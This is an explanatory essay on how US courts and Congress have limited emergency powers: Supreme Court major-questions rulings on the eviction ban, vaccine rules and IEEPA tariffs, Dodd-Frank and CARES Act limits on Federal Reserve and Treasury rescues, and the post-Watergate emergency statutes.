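In June 2021 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave the CDC's eviction ban in place. Kavanaugh, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the ban was unlawful but was willing to let it run until its planned end on 31 July. He warned that extending it further would require a new act of Congress. Congress did not pass one, and on 3 August the CDC issued a new ban for counties with high transmission, which covered at least 80 percent of the country. The Court ended that ban by a 6–3 vote on 26 August in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*.

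The unsigned majority opinion used the list of examples to limit the general words before it. Fumigating a building acts on the disease directly, while an eviction ban reduces infections only if some evicted tenants would have moved while infected. The majority asked whether the CDC, if it could order anything it thought necessary, could also require free grocery delivery for the sick or free high-speed internet for people working from home. It also objected to the scale of the ban. Congress had set aside nearly $50 billion in rent relief, which the majority took as a measure of the economic impact, and the CDC had never used the 1944 law for anything comparable.

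Pennsylvania's highest court had read a similar list broadly when it upheld Governor Wolf's closure order. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, wanted to read the federal law just as broadly. He pointed out that it lets the CDC quarantine people, which restricts them more than an eviction ban restricts landlords. He also objected to deciding the question on an emergency application while the Delta variant was spreading.

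### Vaccination at work and in hospitals

The Court ruled on two federal vaccination rules on 13 January 2022 and reached opposite results.

In November 2021, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, issued an emergency rule for employers with at least 100 workers. It required them to make their workers either get vaccinated or take weekly tests and wear masks. The rule covered about 84 million people. Congress created OSHA in 1970 to secure "safe and healthful working conditions", and it let the agency skip the usual public comment and issue an emergency standard when workers face "grave danger" from harmful agents or "new hazards".

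The Court blocked the rule 6–3 in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*. The majority held that Congress had authorized OSHA to regulate workplace safety, not public health in general. It reasoned that COVID-19 is not an occupational hazard for most workers, because people also catch it at home, at school and at sports events. It also noted that a worker cannot undo a vaccination at the end of the day, and that OSHA had never issued a rule like this in its half century. The decision left OSHA free to regulate jobs with a special risk, such as laboratory research on the virus or work in especially crowded conditions.

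Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan answered in a joint dissent that a new and deadly virus is plainly a new hazard. They argued that nothing in the statute excludes dangers that also exist outside work, and that OSHA has long regulated fire safety and sanitation, which matter at home too. They cited the government's estimate that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The dissenters' reading of the statute's words was more convincing. The majority's best point was that the rule treated a lifeguard and a meatpacker alike although their risks were very different.

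The second rule, from the Department of Health and Human Services, required hospitals and other facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money to have their staff vaccinated, with medical and religious exemptions. The department relied on its power to set conditions that it finds necessary for patients' "health and safety". In *Biden v. Missouri* the Court voted 5–4 to let the rule take effect, with Chief Justice John Roberts and Kavanaugh joining the three liberal justices.

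The majority reasoned that keeping health workers from infecting their patients was exactly the purpose of the department's conditions. The department already required infection control programs, and many states required health workers to have other vaccinations. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the government had assembled the power from scattered provisions, most of them about running the two programs. He added that the federal government had never imposed such a requirement on health workers before.

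Neither statute mentioned vaccines, so the wording cannot explain why the Court blocked the workplace rule and allowed the hospital rule. Roberts and Kavanaugh, the justices in the middle, seem to have cared more about whether each measure was normal for the agency that issued it. They saw it as ordinary for a health department to set terms for hospitals it pays, but not for a workplace safety agency to regulate a third of the working-age population.

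### From evictions to student loans

*West Virginia v. EPA*, decided 6–3 in June 2022, did not concern an emergency, but it was the first case in which a majority of the Court used the name "major questions doctrine". The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits for power plants that reflect the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had read this to include shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewable sources across the whole grid. Roberts conceded that the word "system" could have that meaning, but he thought it very unlikely that Congress had left such a decision to the agency in a little-used part of the statute. He cited the eviction and OSHA rulings among his precedents. Kagan argued in dissent that the Court had invented a special rule to stop agencies from using powers that Congress had given them.

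A year later the Court applied the doctrine to a statute written for emergencies. The HEROES Act of 2003 lets the secretary of education "waive or modify" the rules of federal student aid in connection with a war or national emergency. The Biden administration cited COVID-19 and tried to use the act to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (June 2023) the Court blocked the plan, again by 6–3.

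Roberts first relied on the ordinary meaning of "modify," which he took to be making modest changes, and wrote that the secretary had instead created a new loan forgiveness program. He added that the major questions doctrine led to the same result. The government had argued that an emergency law should be read generously because its purpose is to let officials respond to unforeseen events. Six justices rejected that argument.

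Kagan's dissent, joined by Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, made the strongest case for reading emergency laws broadly. Kagan argued that Congress chose broad words because it could not predict the emergency, and that it limited the power instead by confining it to emergencies and the people they affect. She thought that reading the words narrowly defeats the purpose of passing such a law in advance.

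### Tariffs

*Learning Resources* raised the question of whether the doctrine also limits a president's own emergency powers. Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977, while it was limiting presidential power after Watergate. When a president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act lets him investigate, block, regulate or prohibit many kinds of transactions involving foreign property, including imports. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit. He used the act to put a 25 percent tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods and a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The rate on most Chinese goods peaked at 145 percent.

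On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Roberts wrote the opinion, and the other five justices in the majority joined its analysis of the text. The act's list of powers does not mention tariffs or duties, and the government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made the law partly unconstitutional. Kagan counted 99 combinations of the act's verbs and objects, such as blocking a transfer or prohibiting an acquisition, and found that none raised revenue apart from the disputed one, regulating imports.

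Only Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito dissented. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that only the parts of Roberts's opinion with majority support are binding. *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (King, Farah and Clark, 2026) initially missed this distinction, reporting that the Court had struck down the tariffs on major questions grounds, and had to be corrected.

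Some history supported Kavanaugh. President Nixon imposed a 10 percent tariff on most imports in 1971, and his lawyers defended it under IEEPA's predecessor, which had the same phrase about regulating importation. An appeals court upheld the tariff in 1975, and Congress reused the phrase in IEEPA two years later. Kavanaugh also thought it absurd that a president could ban all imports from China but not charge a one-dollar tariff on them. Roberts answered that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it is a tax, and that one appeals court decision had not settled what the phrase meant.

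The government again asked for an exception for emergency statutes. Roberts refused, quoting a 1952 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis.

Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) calls this refusal a holding that challengers can use in cases about public health, national security and financial stability. "Holding" is too strong, because only three justices joined that passage. But the firm's advice is sound, because a six-justice majority had rejected nearly the same argument in *Nebraska*.

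The firm's other claim, that foreign affairs offers no "safe harbor" from the doctrine, is less certain. Roberts confined his reasoning to tariffs, which the Constitution assigns to Congress alone in peacetime, and left open whether the doctrine applies to other foreign affairs powers. Gorsuch accepted that it may have less force where the president has his own constitutional power, such as over the armed forces. The three dissenters would not apply it to foreign affairs at all, and Kavanaugh wondered whether the tariff ruling would apply to any other case. Sanctions and export controls are the most likely next tests, and a lawsuit over AI models has already invoked the doctrine.

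Gorsuch also argued that courts should be strict because, if they read a doubtful statute in the president's favor, Congress can take the power back only by passing a law, which the president will veto. State legislators had the same problem with governors. Kavanaugh replied that Congress has other ways to apply pressure, above all its control of agencies' annual funding. That is true, but a budget fight is a much weaker tool than a simple majority vote to end an emergency.

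The ruling may limit presidents less than it first appears. Kavanaugh, who thought the tariffs were lawful, listed several other statutes that allow them, though most require more procedure. In his view, the majority had in essence decided only that Trump "checked the wrong statutory box". Trump told reporters on the day of the ruling that he had found other ways to impose the tariffs, according to King and colleagues.

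### Whether the rulings are a backlash

Some evidence suggests that these rulings, like the state laws of 2021, were a reaction to pandemic measures. The eviction and OSHA rulings came while state legislatures were cutting governors' powers, and the student loan plan also rested on the COVID-19 emergency. At least one justice was openly angry about the pandemic response. Gorsuch wrote in 2023 that Americans may have lived through the greatest peacetime intrusions on civil liberties in US history.

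The major questions doctrine is older than the pandemic. In 1980 four justices used similar reasoning to reject OSHA's limit on workers' exposure to benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. In 2000 a majority held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, although nicotine fits the statutory definition of a drug. That opinion cited a 1986 article on major questions by Breyer, who later dissented in the pandemic eviction and OSHA cases. Kavanaugh was applying the doctrine as an appeals court judge by 2012.

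Gorsuch traces the principle much further back, to a 1765 English ruling against the seizure of an author's papers and an 1897 decision that a federal commission could not set railroad rates without a clear grant of power. Barrett, however, thinks the old American cases were simply attempts to work out what Congress meant, and Gorsuch concedes that the principle may have been less visible for a time in the late twentieth century.

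*Biden v. Missouri* is also hard to explain as backlash. Vaccine mandates were among the most resented pandemic measures, yet the Court upheld one for millions of health workers on the same day it blocked OSHA's.

The tariff case shows that the doctrine can restrain a Republican president, but also that few justices apply it regardless of party. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett voted against the president in both *Nebraska* and *Learning Resources*. The three justices appointed by Democratic presidents, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, voted for Biden's plan and against Trump's tariffs. The other three Republican appointees, Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, did the reverse. All six gave legal reasons for the difference, and Kavanaugh had voted for Biden's health-worker rule, so the split doesn't prove partisanship. Still, party explains these six justices' votes better than hostility to pandemic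 measures does.

The pandemic probably mattered mainly because it produced cases. Congress was unwilling to legislate, so agencies facing a new problem read old statutes as broadly as they could. The justices who already favored the doctrine then had several chances to apply it within two years.

### What a drafter has to write

The safest course is to name the power. Gorsuch wrote that "tariff" or "duty" would have been enough in IEEPA, and so would a phrase such as "tax on imported goods". Barrett would accept less obvious clues. Kavanaugh asks four questions:

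- Is the government using an old statute for a power that nobody expected when Congress passed it?
- How have earlier officials interpreted the statute?
- Does the action fit the agency's usual work?
- Is the wording obscure, or tucked away in a minor provision?

A drafter cannot know which justices will hear the case, so it makes sense to satisfy Gorsuch, who demands the most explicit authorization. If Congress wants the CDC to be able to stop evictions in an epidemic, the statute should mention evictions. Congress should also give each power to an agency that already does similar work, since OSHA lost partly because the majority thought it had gone beyond workplace safety into public health.

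General phrases at the end of a list are still worth including, but they can't support a major action on their own. The phrase "other measures" did not save the eviction ban. In 1976, however, the Court let President Ford charge license fees on imported oil under a law that allowed him to take "such action" as he deemed necessary to adjust imports. Roberts distinguished that law from IEEPA partly because the oil law mentioned duties in a neighboring provision.

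A named power with a ceiling and an end date is much easier to defend than an unlimited one, though the Court has not required such limits. Roberts contrasted IEEPA with other tariff laws, one of which caps the rate at 15 percent and the duration at 150 days. He treated such caps as a sign of how Congress acts when it means to hand over a power.

A serious drawback of this advice is that legislators have to foresee an emergency to name the powers it will require. The members of Congress who passed the 1944 health law were thinking about fumigation and infected animals. Gorsuch answers that Congress can legislate again when something new happens. But in the eviction case, Congress had a month's warning from Kavanaugh and did not pass a law.

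Long disuse is a harder problem for drafters to solve. The Court counted it against the government in the eviction, OSHA and tariff cases, yet an emergency power may properly go unused for decades. Kavanaugh objected that Congress had not designed IEEPA as a "use-it-or-lose-it" source of authority. A drafter could add a sentence stating that disuse is not evidence against the power, but it is unclear how much weight judges would give that sentence.

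## Limits on Federal Reserve and Treasury rescues after 2008

The Supreme Court limited federal emergency action in the eviction and tariff cases by reading old statutes narrowly, but after the 2008 financial crisis Congress imposed the limits. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, had each stretched a law from the 1930s to stop a panic. The government made a profit on both rescues, but Congress still restricted both powers. Even so, officials could still do a lot during the 2020 pandemic and the 2023 run on regional banks.

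### The guarantee of money market funds

A money market fund pools investors' cash and buys safe short-term debt, such as Treasury bills and commercial paper (debt issued by companies). It aims to keep each share worth $1, so investors treat it much like a bank account, although it has no deposit insurance. In 2008 these funds held about $3.5 trillion.

The Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of commercial paper from Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day the fund reported that its shares were worth 97 cents. *United States*, a Yale case study from the New Bagehot Project, explains why this caused a panic. Other funds' shares had fallen below $1 before, but in all but one case a parent firm had made up the difference. Reserve Primary's managers couldn't, and investors who had thought such a loss almost impossible began to leave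 other funds as well. They withdrew $439 billion between 10 September and 1 October, and many funds had to sell assets at low prices to pay them.

On 19 September 2008 the Treasury announced that it would guarantee money market funds, and President Bush approved up to $50 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to back the guarantee. Treasury secretaries can normally spend only what Congress has appropriated, but this fund is an exception, as Brookings' *What is the Exchange Stabilization Fund?* (2020) explains. Congress created it in 1934 so that the Treasury could buy and sell currencies and gold to steady the dollar, and a secretary can use it with few restrictions if the president consents.

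The guarantee covered only money that investors already had in a fund on 19 September, because officials feared that an open-ended guarantee would pull deposits out of banks. Funds paid a fee, at first 0.01 to 0.015 percent of their assets for three months. Steven Shafran, who led the work at the Treasury, called the guarantee "death insurance" because a fund could claim on it only by closing. If a fund's share value fell below 99.5 cents, its parent company could top it up. Otherwise the fund had to sell all its assets, and the Treasury would pay investors the shortfall. Parent companies therefore had a strong reason to rescue their own funds.

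The Treasury's guarantee program for money market funds covered 93 percent of the industry's assets, more than $3.2 trillion. The government had first projected losses of $2.5 billion, but no fund ever made a claim. The program earned about $1.2 billion in fees, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Expiration of Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (2009). On the day the guarantee was announced, the Fed also announced a program to help the funds sell their assets, and scholars still disagree about how much the guarantee did to stop the run.

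The legal basis for the Treasury's guarantee of money market funds was weak. The statute lets the secretary "deal in gold, foreign exchange, and other instruments of credit and securities", consistent with US obligations to the International Monetary Fund on "a stable system of exchange rates". *Treasury Announces Guaranty Program for Money Market Funds*, the U.S. Treasury's press release of 19 September, summarized this as promoting "international financial stability", which is much broader. Officials also argued that the run on the funds had made exchange markets more volatile. Menand (2021), in *The Federal Reserve and the 2020 Economic and Financial Crisis*, objects that guaranteeing the obligations of private investment companies is not dealing in gold, currencies or credit instruments.

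### The ban and its suspension

On 3 October 2008, two weeks after the Treasury announced the guarantee, Congress passed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which gave the Treasury $700 billion to deal with the crisis. One section of the act limited the Treasury's use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund. According to the U.S. Code's *Exchange Stabilization Fund reimbursement*, the secretary may not use the fund for "any future guaranty programs" for the money market industry. Because the ban covered only future programs, the existing guarantee could run until September 2009. The section also required the Treasury to repay the fund for any cost of the guarantee out of the new appropriation.

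Congress did not state its reasons in the section, but the repayment rule suggests that it accepted this guarantee, whose cost it took over, and objected to a secretary being able to guarantee trillions of dollars without a vote. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to monitor the crisis programs, spelled out the concern in 2009. It complained that the Treasury had offered no legal analysis, and warned that the same reasoning could justify using the fund for other domestic purposes. The panel also thought the industry would now expect the government to step in whenever it was in trouble.

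The money market fund industry expected help and got it in March 2020, when the pandemic caused another rush out of the funds. The ban was still in force, so the Treasury could not repeat its 2008 guarantee. On 18 March the Fed instead offered loans to banks that bought assets from the funds, and the Treasury put up $10 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to cover losses. Menand points out that this did not explicitly guarantee anyone's shares but did support the industry, which made it hard to reconcile with the ban.

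Nine days later, the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law, suspended the ban until the end of 2020. Any new guarantee had to end by then and could cover no more than an investor had held the day before the guarantee began. The act also permitted federal guarantees of uninsured bank deposits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury and Federal Reserve Financial Assistance in Title IV* (2020). The Treasury never brought back the money market guarantee, and the ban took effect again on schedule.

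The ban covered only one industry and one kind of support, and the Exchange Stabilization Fund is otherwise as flexible as before. The Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026) describes it as money that the Treasury secretary can use quickly, for any purpose and without congressional approval. In 2025 the Treasury used the fund to support Argentina.

### Section 13(3) in 2008

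The Fed normally lends to banks. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend more widely in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Congress added the section in 1932, when banks were refusing loans to sound businesses. The Fed made 123 loans under it over the next four years, worth $1.5 million in all, and then made none to nonbanks until 2008. *Federal Reserve*, a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on emergency lending, quotes a 2002 review in which some people saw the section as a harmless anachronism and others as "a ticking time bomb of political chicanery".

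Before 2010, Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act set few conditions on emergency lending. Five of the Fed's seven governors had to agree that circumstances were unusual and exigent, the borrower had to be unable to get enough credit elsewhere, and the loan had to be secured to the Fed's satisfaction.

In 2008 the Fed used the section to support whole groups of borrowers and to rescue particular firms. It opened six programs for groups such as the dealers who trade government bonds and the companies that issue commercial paper, though one of the six was never needed. In March it helped JP Morgan Chase take over the investment bank Bear Stearns with a $29 billion loan to finance the purchase of Bear's troubled assets. In September it gave the insurer AIG an $85 billion credit line. It later joined the Treasury and the deposit insurer in guaranteeing more than $300 billion of Citigroup's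 assets, and agreed to a similar arrangement for Bank of America that the parties never completed.

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allowed the Fed to make loans but not to buy bad assets. The Fed got around this by creating companies called Maiden Lane and lending them the money to buy the assets from Bear Stearns and AIG. Legally these were loans, but in practice the assets had moved from the firms to the Fed.

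Lending under the section peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. Borrowers repaid all of it, and the Fed made more than $30 billion, but the crisis changed how the public and Congress saw the Fed. Many people objected to the secrecy about who had borrowed and to public money for firms they blamed for the crisis. The choice of firms was also hard to explain. The Fed let Lehman Brothers fail, and its chairman, Ben Bernanke, later testified that Lehman did not have enough collateral, but the collateral for some other rescues was also doubtful. The economist Laurence Ball has argued that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson pressed Bernanke not to lend because Paulson did not want to be known as "Mr. Bailout".

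### The Dodd-Frank rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 kept the Fed's power to help whole markets and tried to end its power to save single firms. The main rules are:

- **Broad eligibility.** The Fed may lend only through a program with "broad-based eligibility". It may not design a program to take assets off one company's books or to keep one company out of bankruptcy. In a rule of 2015, the Fed set the minimum at five eligible borrowers.
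- **Treasury approval.** The Treasury secretary must approve a program before it starts. The Fed's rule requires approval for renewals as well.
- **Solvency.** Borrowers may not be insolvent, which under the act means in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. The Fed added firms that had generally not paid their undisputed debts in the previous 90 days, but it lets a borrower certify its own solvency.
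- **Security.** The collateral or other protection must be enough to shield taxpayers from losses.
- **Disclosure.** The Fed must explain a program to Congress within seven days and report every 30 days. It must publish borrowers' names a year after the program ends.

In return for limiting the Fed's emergency lending, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Orderly Liquidation Authority, a process for winding down a large failing financial company without an ordinary bankruptcy. Bernanke agreed that with this process in place, the Fed no longer needed to lend to individual firms like Bear Stearns and AIG.

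Some Republicans thought the limits too weak, and the House passed bills to tighten them in 2015 and again in the next Congress, but neither became law. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, warned that such restrictions would "essentially repeal" what was left of its ability to act in a crisis. *An Essay on The Fed and the U.S. Treasury*, by the law professor Scott (2021), recalls that every Treasury and Fed official he spoke to disliked the existing limits in private but called them acceptable in public. He says they did so partly to prevent worse limits and partly because anyone who objected risked appearing to side with Wall Street. This is one man's report of private conversations, but it is a reason not to rely much on officials' public statements that the limits were harmless.

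### How a 2020 lending program worked

The Fed had its first three pandemic programs ready by 18 March 2020, all modeled on those of 2008 and all approved by Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin. As in 2008, the Fed bought commercial paper with no collateral behind it, but because of the new security rule, the Treasury first put in $10 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to absorb losses.

On 27 March the CARES Act gave the Treasury at least $454 billion to back Fed lending on a much larger scale. One example was the Main Street program for small and mid-sized businesses. Details of the program come mostly from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non-Bank Emergency Lending* (2021). Scott is president of the committee, a research group funded partly by members of the finance industry.

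The Fed's governors and Mnuchin approved the program. The Fed then used a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold certain assets, much as it had used Maiden Lane. The Treasury promised to invest up to $75 billion in the vehicle and paid in half of that. The Fed would lend the vehicle the rest of what it needed to buy up to $600 billion of loans.

Businesses applied for loans through their own banks, not the Fed. Under the version for new loans, a business could have up to 15,000 employees or up to $5 billion in annual revenue. The bank checked the business's finances and lent it between $100,000 and $35 million for five years, at an interest rate three percentage points above a standard benchmark. The business's total debt, including the new loan, could not exceed four times its 2019 earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. The bank then sold 95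 percent of the loan to the vehicle and kept 5 percent, so that it had a reason to lend carefully.

If the business failed to repay, the bank lost money on its 5 percent and the vehicle lost money on the rest. The Treasury's investment absorbed the vehicle's losses first, so at the planned size, the vehicle could have lost 12.5 percent of the value of its loans before the Fed lost anything.

This arrangement met each of the Dodd-Frank rules. Thousands of businesses were eligible, and the Treasury secretary had approved the program. Each borrower certified that it could pay its debts and did not expect to go bankrupt within 90 days. The Treasury's money took the place of collateral that the businesses didn't have, and the Fed published the borrowers' names every month.

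But the program arguably did not meet another Dodd-Frank condition, that emergency lending provide "liquidity to the financial system". A loan to a factory or a restaurant chain does not obviously do that. Menand thinks most of the lending to businesses and cities would have been unlawful under the 2010 rules alone. In his view, it was arguably lawful only because the CARES Act clearly assumed that such lending would happen, and so implicitly suspended the condition.

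### How much of the money officials used

Officials used little of the money. Of the $454 billion in the CARES Act, the Treasury committed $195 billion to the programs and invested $102.5 billion. The programs could have bought about $2 trillion of loans and bonds, but the most they held at any time was $40.5 billion, or about 2 percent. The Main Street Lending Program bought $16.5 billion of loans. Because the Treasury had put $37.5 billion into that program, the Fed would have lost nothing even if no borrower had repaid anything. A program to buy state and city debt bought from only two issuers.

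The Fed's announcement that it would buy company bonds if necessary had most of the program's effect, because it made investors willing to buy bonds again. Low use of the program therefore doesn't mean that it failed. Small businesses couldn't benefit in this way because they borrow from banks, not the bond market. They needed actual loans, and bank lending to businesses fell in 2020 if forgivable pandemic loans are excluded.

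Causes other than the Dodd-Frank security rule also contributed to this caution. Mnuchin told reporters in April that he expected to get the money back, and that Congress would have provided grants if it had wanted him to lose it. Menand notes that the high interest rates came partly from a requirement the Fed had written into its own 2015 rule. Emergency lending had also fallen short of its targets before Dodd-Frank. The Treasury had envisaged a 2008 program to revive the market for securities backed by consumer and business loans reaching $1 trillion, but it peaked at $48 billion.

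### How the programs ended

On 19 November 2020, about two weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election, Mnuchin wrote to the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, telling him to close the programs that used CARES Act money at the end of the year and asking for the unused money back. The Fed objected publicly that the economy was "still-strained and vulnerable". But the programs were due to expire, and the Fed could not renew them without the secretary's approval.

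The Fed's position on the money was stronger. The CARES Act barred new loans and investments from "remaining funds" after the end of the year, but the Treasury had already invested this money, and a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service doubted that the restriction covered it. Powell still agreed the next day to return it.

A new secretary could still have reopened the programs with other money. Senator Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, tried to prevent this in the relief bill Congress was negotiating in December. He argued that the programs had served their purpose and that Democrats might use them to give cheap loans to states and cities without a vote in Congress. The worry had some basis, since the House had passed a bill in May that would have extended Fed lending to more kinds of borrowers. Democrats replied that he was weakening the Fed just before Biden took office.

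Under the law of 27 December 2020, the CARES Act programs could make no new loans or purchases after the end of the year, except for Main Street, which got a few extra days. The law also forbids the Treasury to use the Exchange Stabilization Fund to back a new program that is the same as one of them, except the one that dated from 2008. Toomey had wanted to bar any "similar" program, but the negotiators settled on "same", which prohibits much less. Labonte (2021), an economist at the Congressional Research Service, lists the programs the Fed may not reopen as those for corporate bonds, state and city debt, and Main Street.

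The committee thinks a future secretary could still back a program that was similar but not the same, though nobody has tested how different it would have to be. Changing the interest rate and the size of eligible firms might satisfy a court, but the Fed's lawyers would have to make that judgment during a crisis.

This curtailment was unusual because few people had a grievance about how the powers had been used. The Fed's programs had not forced anyone to do anything and had lent very little. Toomey was mostly concerned about what the next administration might do. By contrast, the state legislatures that limited governors in 2021 were reacting to orders that had closed businesses and kept people at home.

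### The bank lending program of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, failed on Friday, 10 March 2023. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money when they learned of the losses. Many other banks held similar bonds. On Sunday, the Fed announced the Bank Term Funding Program under Section 13(3). Any eligible bank could borrow for up to a year against government-backed bonds, which the Fed valued at face value instead of market price. A bank with a $100 bond that would sell for $85 could borrow $100 against it instead of selling it at a loss to pay depositors.

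The Fed's 2023 Bank Term Funding Program followed the process Congress set in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. It was open to the whole banking system, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it and put up $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund. The December 2020 law did not block it because none of the programs that law covers had lent to banks against their bonds. Silicon Valley Bank got no loan from the program. The deposit insurer took the bank over and protected all its depositors under a different law, while its shareholders lost their money, which is close to what Congress wanted for a failing firm when it passed Dodd-Frank.

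The security rule did not prevent generous terms. The Fed could lend $100 against a bond worth $85, which does not look fully secured, but it could also pursue the bank's other assets if the bank didn't repay, and it had $25 billion from the Treasury as a further backstop. Lending passed $160 billion in early 2024. By then some banks were borrowing because the Fed paid them more interest on deposits than the loans cost, so the Fed raised its lending rate to stop this. It made no new loans after 11 March 2024.

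### Whether the limits did harm

The speed of later rescues suggests that the limits did little harm. In March 2020 the Fed announced six programs within a week, before the CARES Act passed, and in 2023 it acted over a weekend. In both cases, the need for the Treasury secretary's approval seems to have caused no delay visible to outsiders. In 2020 the Fed also lent to kinds of borrowers it had not helped in 2008, such as cities and mid-sized businesses. *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19* (Labonte 2020) describes this as going further than the Fed had in the financial crisis. This fits the pattern Higgs describes, since officials took the programs of 2008 as the starting point for the next crisis even though Congress had tightened the law in between.

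Not every rescue now needs money from Congress. The Exchange Stabilization Fund had about $95 billion available at the end of 2020. Planned lending was ten times the Treasury's promised investment in the corporate bond program and eight times in the Main Street program. At those ratios, $95 billion could support between $760 billion and $950 billion of lending, more than the Fed's emergency lending at its peak in 2008. This estimate is generous because part of the fund is in foreign currencies and riskier loans would need more backing per dollar. It also assumes that the fund can lawfully be used this way, which Menand doubts unless Congress has said so.

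The case that the limits do harm is strongest where a rescue would need Congress. In 2008 the Treasury announced its guarantee of money market funds three days after Reserve Primary's loss. Congress took much longer to act. The House voted down the $700 billion rescue bill on 29 September and passed a revised version only on 3 October. If the ban on guarantees had existed then, the Treasury would have had to wait for Congress while investors pulled out $439 billion, with only the Fed's lending to help. The quick suspension of the ban in 2020 is weak reassurance, because Congress was passing an enormous relief bill anyway and nobody could blame money market funds for the pandemic. Members would find it harder to vote for a guarantee in a crisis that they blamed on the financial industry.

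For anyone who wants the Fed to be independent of politics, Treasury approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The power to refuse approval lets a secretary dictate a program's terms in practice, since the Fed is unlikely to abandon a rescue over details. In November 2020, a secretary who was about to leave office also ended programs that the Fed wanted to keep. The damage was probably small, since most of the programs were hardly in use and the economy did not collapse afterward. The same decision in the middle of a panic could do great damage.

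Disclosure may lead firms to put off borrowing for fear of looking weak, and emergency lending works badly if they wait too long. The Federal Reserve gave this reason for delaying the release of borrowers' names in its market programs in 2020, while it published names from the CARES Act programs monthly. Congress had allowed such a delay, which suggests that it took the problem seriously.

Scott, who once opposed the Dodd-Frank limits, now thinks that lending with a serious risk of loss is a form of public spending, so elected officials should control it openly, while the Fed should be free to make safe loans without the Treasury's permission. Britain's system is fairly close to this. The Bank of England can lend on its own to firms that it judges sound, but needs the Treasury's approval to lend to those at risk. In exceptional cases the Treasury can direct it to make a risky loan, and then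 covers the losses. On this view, the limits are meant to make the Fed depend on elected officials, and the main flaw in the American version is that it requires the Treasury secretary's approval for safe loans as well as risky ones.

The crises of 2020 and 2023 did not test the rule against rescuing a single firm. The pandemic threatened whole markets, and in 2023 the trouble was at banks, which the deposit insurer already had the power to take over. If a large insurer like AIG were about to fail, the Fed could no longer lend to it alone, and officials would have to rely on the Orderly Liquidation Authority, which they have never used.

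## Limits on presidential emergency powers after Watergate and how they weakened

Congress's limits on financial rescues after 2008 have mostly held, but the more ambitious limits it put on presidents in the 1970s, after the Vietnam War and Watergate, have worked much less well. The three main statutes are still in force, but in 1983 the Supreme Court took away the power Congress had relied on most, which was to end an emergency by majority vote.

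### The emergencies that nobody ended

In 1973 a Senate special committee found that the United States was still legally in four national emergencies. President Roosevelt had declared one in 1933, when banks were failing, and President Truman another in 1950, during the Korean War. President Nixon had added two more. No law set an end date, so the special powers lasted decades longer than the crises. Officials were still using Truman's emergency to run the embargo on Cuba.

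The committee worked while Congress was learning about Watergate, the secret bombing of Cambodia and COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert campaign against domestic political groups. The committee's findings led to the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the four old emergencies and set rules for new ones, Becky Little writes for History.com.

### How the three laws were meant to work

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over Nixon's veto. It requires a president who sends troops to fight without a declaration of war to tell Congress within 48 hours. The president must withdraw the troops after 60 days unless Congress authorizes the fighting, but can take up to 30 more days if they need that time to leave safely. Congress can also order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature.

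Under the National Emergencies Act, a president declares an emergency by proclamation, sends it to Congress and publishes it. The president must name the statutes he plans to use, because the act grants no powers. *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) cites a count of 150 statutory provisions that a declaration may make available. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Every six months, each chamber is supposed to meet to consider a vote on ending it. The 1976 version of the act let Congress end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution.

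The act does not define an emergency or require a president to prove that one exists. It was designed to rely on procedure and on Congress's power to end an emergency.

IEEPA, the law Trump later used for his tariffs, replaced part of a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. Congress wrote the 1917 law for wartime and in 1933 extended it to any national emergency, which let presidents control foreign transactions in peacetime. In 1977 Congress limited the old law to war and passed IEEPA as a narrower law for peacetime. Under IEEPA the president could use the powers only against the foreign threat he had declared. He could freeze foreign property but not confiscate it, and he had to consult Congress and report to it. The House committee behind the bill wrote that emergencies are by nature rare and brief.

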